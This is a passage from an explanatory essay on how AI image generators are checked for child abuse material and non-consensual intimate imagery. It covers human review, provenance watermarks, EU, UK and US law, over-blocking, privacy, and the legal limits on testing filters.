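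The speed of human review determines how quickly companies can act on flagged content. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* says the company, which makes image and video generators, scans everything users provide, reviews all flagged content by hand and sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025. The number of reports cannot measure how well the filters work, because it could rise with either more abuse or better detection.

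A review that takes hours can help rescue a child, identify an offender or add a hash for blocking later copies, but it is too slow to stop an image that a user expects in seconds. The new classifier could run before the image is delivered, but OpenAI's published comparison with its older tool used uploads, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would work on newly generated images.

### Marking where a picture came from

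Provenance marks, such as the C2PA metadata and SynthID watermark on OpenAI's pictures, help people trace a picture after release. C2PA attaches a signed record of a file's origin, which anyone with suitable software can read. The record is lost when someone takes a screenshot of the picture or a website strips its metadata. SynthID is embedded in the pixels, so it can survive some of the handling that removes metadata. OpenAI presents the two as complementary for this reason.

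A mark can help a social network label a picture as AI-generated, or help an investigator decide which company to ask for records. It doesn't show whether the person in the picture gave consent. The lack of a mark doesn't prove that a picture is real either, because many generators don't add one and someone may have removed it.

A mark also does little to help when a picture causes harm whether or not people believe it. A label on a fake photograph of a politician may correct a viewer's mistake, but the victim of a sexual deepfake suffers even if every viewer knows it is fake. If a service marks only the finished file, any preview it sends earlier is unmarked.

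### What the law requires

Governments have mostly regulated the harmful picture, or the platform that spreads it, without saying when an image generator must check its output.

The European Union's ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate imagery of people who have not consented applies from 2 December 2026. It is part of a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act. The ban concerns what an AI system may be used to produce, and leaves the provider to choose among safer training, prompt filters and output filters. The obvious way to reduce the legal risk is to hold each picture until a filter has checked it. Since no filter can detect whether someone consented, a cautious provider will probably also refuse all nude or sexual pictures of people who appear to be real.

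The UK's Online Safety Act comes closer to requiring checks before content is posted. It obliges platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering the most serious kinds (including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent), and remove illegal content swiftly once they know about it. The Act doesn't prescribe an output filter, but a platform with its own image generator might find it hard to argue that posting images before checking them was proportionate.

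Lawmakers developed the Act before chatbots were widely used, and as passed it mainly covered search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content. A chatbot that shows a picture only to the person who requested it could therefore fall outside rules that cover the same model on a social network. Creating an intimate image of an adult without consent has been a crime in England and Wales since February 2026, but that law is aimed at the person who makes or requests the image.

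Ofcom can impose large fines and ask a court to disrupt a service. In January 2026, the government also confirmed plans to ban "nudification" tools, which make clothed people appear naked. Burton notes in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X* that there is a question over whether the ban would cover a general-purpose system such as Grok, which can do this among many other things. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. Because these measures target sharing, they take effect after an image has been made.

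In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A separate federal law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC when they learn of it, but not to search for it. One reason is that if the government compelled the search, a court might treat the company as its agent and exclude the evidence on constitutional grounds.

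| Rule | What it requires | Explicit check before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban, from 2 December 2026 | No AI-generated abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery | No, but a strong incentive |
| UK Online Safety Act | Risk assessment, prevention and swift removal | No, though prevention may call for one |
| US Take It Down Act | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request | No |
| US reporting law | Report known child sexual abuse material | No |

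In the earlier invented example, sending unchecked previews exposed a forbidden picture for 10 seconds. A platform could meet the American 48-hour removal deadline and still leave a picture in public thousands of times longer. The deadline suits a platform that receives pictures from many sources and may first hear of one from the victim, but an operator that generates a picture knows about it before anyone else does.

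Enforcement is even slower. X announced its first limits on Grok within three days of Ofcom opening its investigation, but nine months later Ofcom had not reached a provisional decision. By law, Ofcom must give any company it finds in breach a chance to respond before making a final decision. Ofcom's attention may have changed X's behaviour sooner than any penalty could, but press coverage and pressure from politicians came at the same time.

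### Over-blocking and wrongful reports

Stricter rules give providers a reason to block more, because a company risks a fine if it releases a forbidden picture, while a user whose harmless picture is blocked usually has no legal claim. Such mistaken blocks would often affect medical illustrators, artists and people editing their own photographs.

Wrongly flagging a picture as child abuse can do more damage than removing the picture. A classifier that analyzes only the picture cannot detect why somebody took it. In 2022, The New York Times reported that Google had closed a father's account after he photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

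Defenders of these systems reply that classifiers can send pictures to trained reviewers for a decision, and that OpenAI's new classifier is meant to send them fewer innocent pictures. Milder first penalties also limit the harm of a mistake, since losing ChatGPT for a day is much less serious than being reported to the police.

ChatGPT's pause has a drawback for users it flags by mistake. Infobae reports that the conversation disappears from the user's history and cannot be reopened. Users who want to appeal therefore cannot reread what was flagged. There is good reason to remove abusive material, but a provider could keep a restricted copy for the appeal without showing it to the user again.

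### Privacy

Monitoring across requests means keeping records about everyone to find a few offenders. Reports to the authorities can include internet addresses and device identifiers. OpenAI suggests hashing email addresses for use as safety identifiers, but this only partly protects users, because anyone who has an address and knows the hashing method can compute the same code and look for a match.

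OpenAI responds that only trained staff see the material, and only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse. This limits how many people read private conversations, but the automated scanning remains, and a high false-positive rate would send many innocent conversations to reviewers. The loss of privacy therefore depends partly on error rates that most suppliers keep secret. François and colleagues say this secrecy has already halted some child-safety programmes in the EU, where policymakers lacked evidence of how well the tools worked.

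Checking images before release can sometimes protect privacy better than monitoring accounts. An output filter can examine an image and return a verdict without storing anything. Account monitoring needs a history of user activity, though a provider could keep that history for a short time and restrict it to flagged sessions.

### Testing for pictures that are illegal to make

Developers normally test a filter by trying to defeat it. OpenAI explains that US law makes this kind of testing illegal for child sexual abuse material, because it bans possessing or creating such material even when the material is simulated and the purpose is safety. A company would therefore break the law if its generator produced such an image during a test.

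OpenAI wants statutory protection for responsible testing and reporting, and has supported a bill in New York for that purpose. In November 2025, the UK government proposed authorising particular organisations to test models. The objection to any exemption is that it could permit people to create abusive images, and might protect someone who uses testing as a pretext. Limiting the exemption to named organisations with secure systems and audits would address much of this objection, but would exclude most independent researchers.

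Classifiers are easier to test lawfully than generators. François and colleagues propose that a body such as NCMEC hold a secure collection of verified material. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive error rates by type of content and group of children, without seeing the images. Running every supplier's product on the same collection would also show whether the racial gap in OpenAI's classifier is unusual.

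This doesn't solve the problem for a generator, because testing one requires it to produce an image. Developers can check separately whether a model refuses to make sexual pictures of adults and whether its filters recognise children, then infer how the system would handle the combination. The inference may be wrong, since a generator can combine concepts that never appeared together in its training data.

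Some people in the field also worry that publishing a classifier's weaknesses helps offenders. François and colleagues reply that determined offenders find weaknesses anyway, while safety teams can't compensate for weaknesses they don't know about. This argument is persuasive for broad results, such as error rates by race or type of image, which teams can use to decide where to add human review. It would not justify publishing the specific images or requests that got past the classifier.
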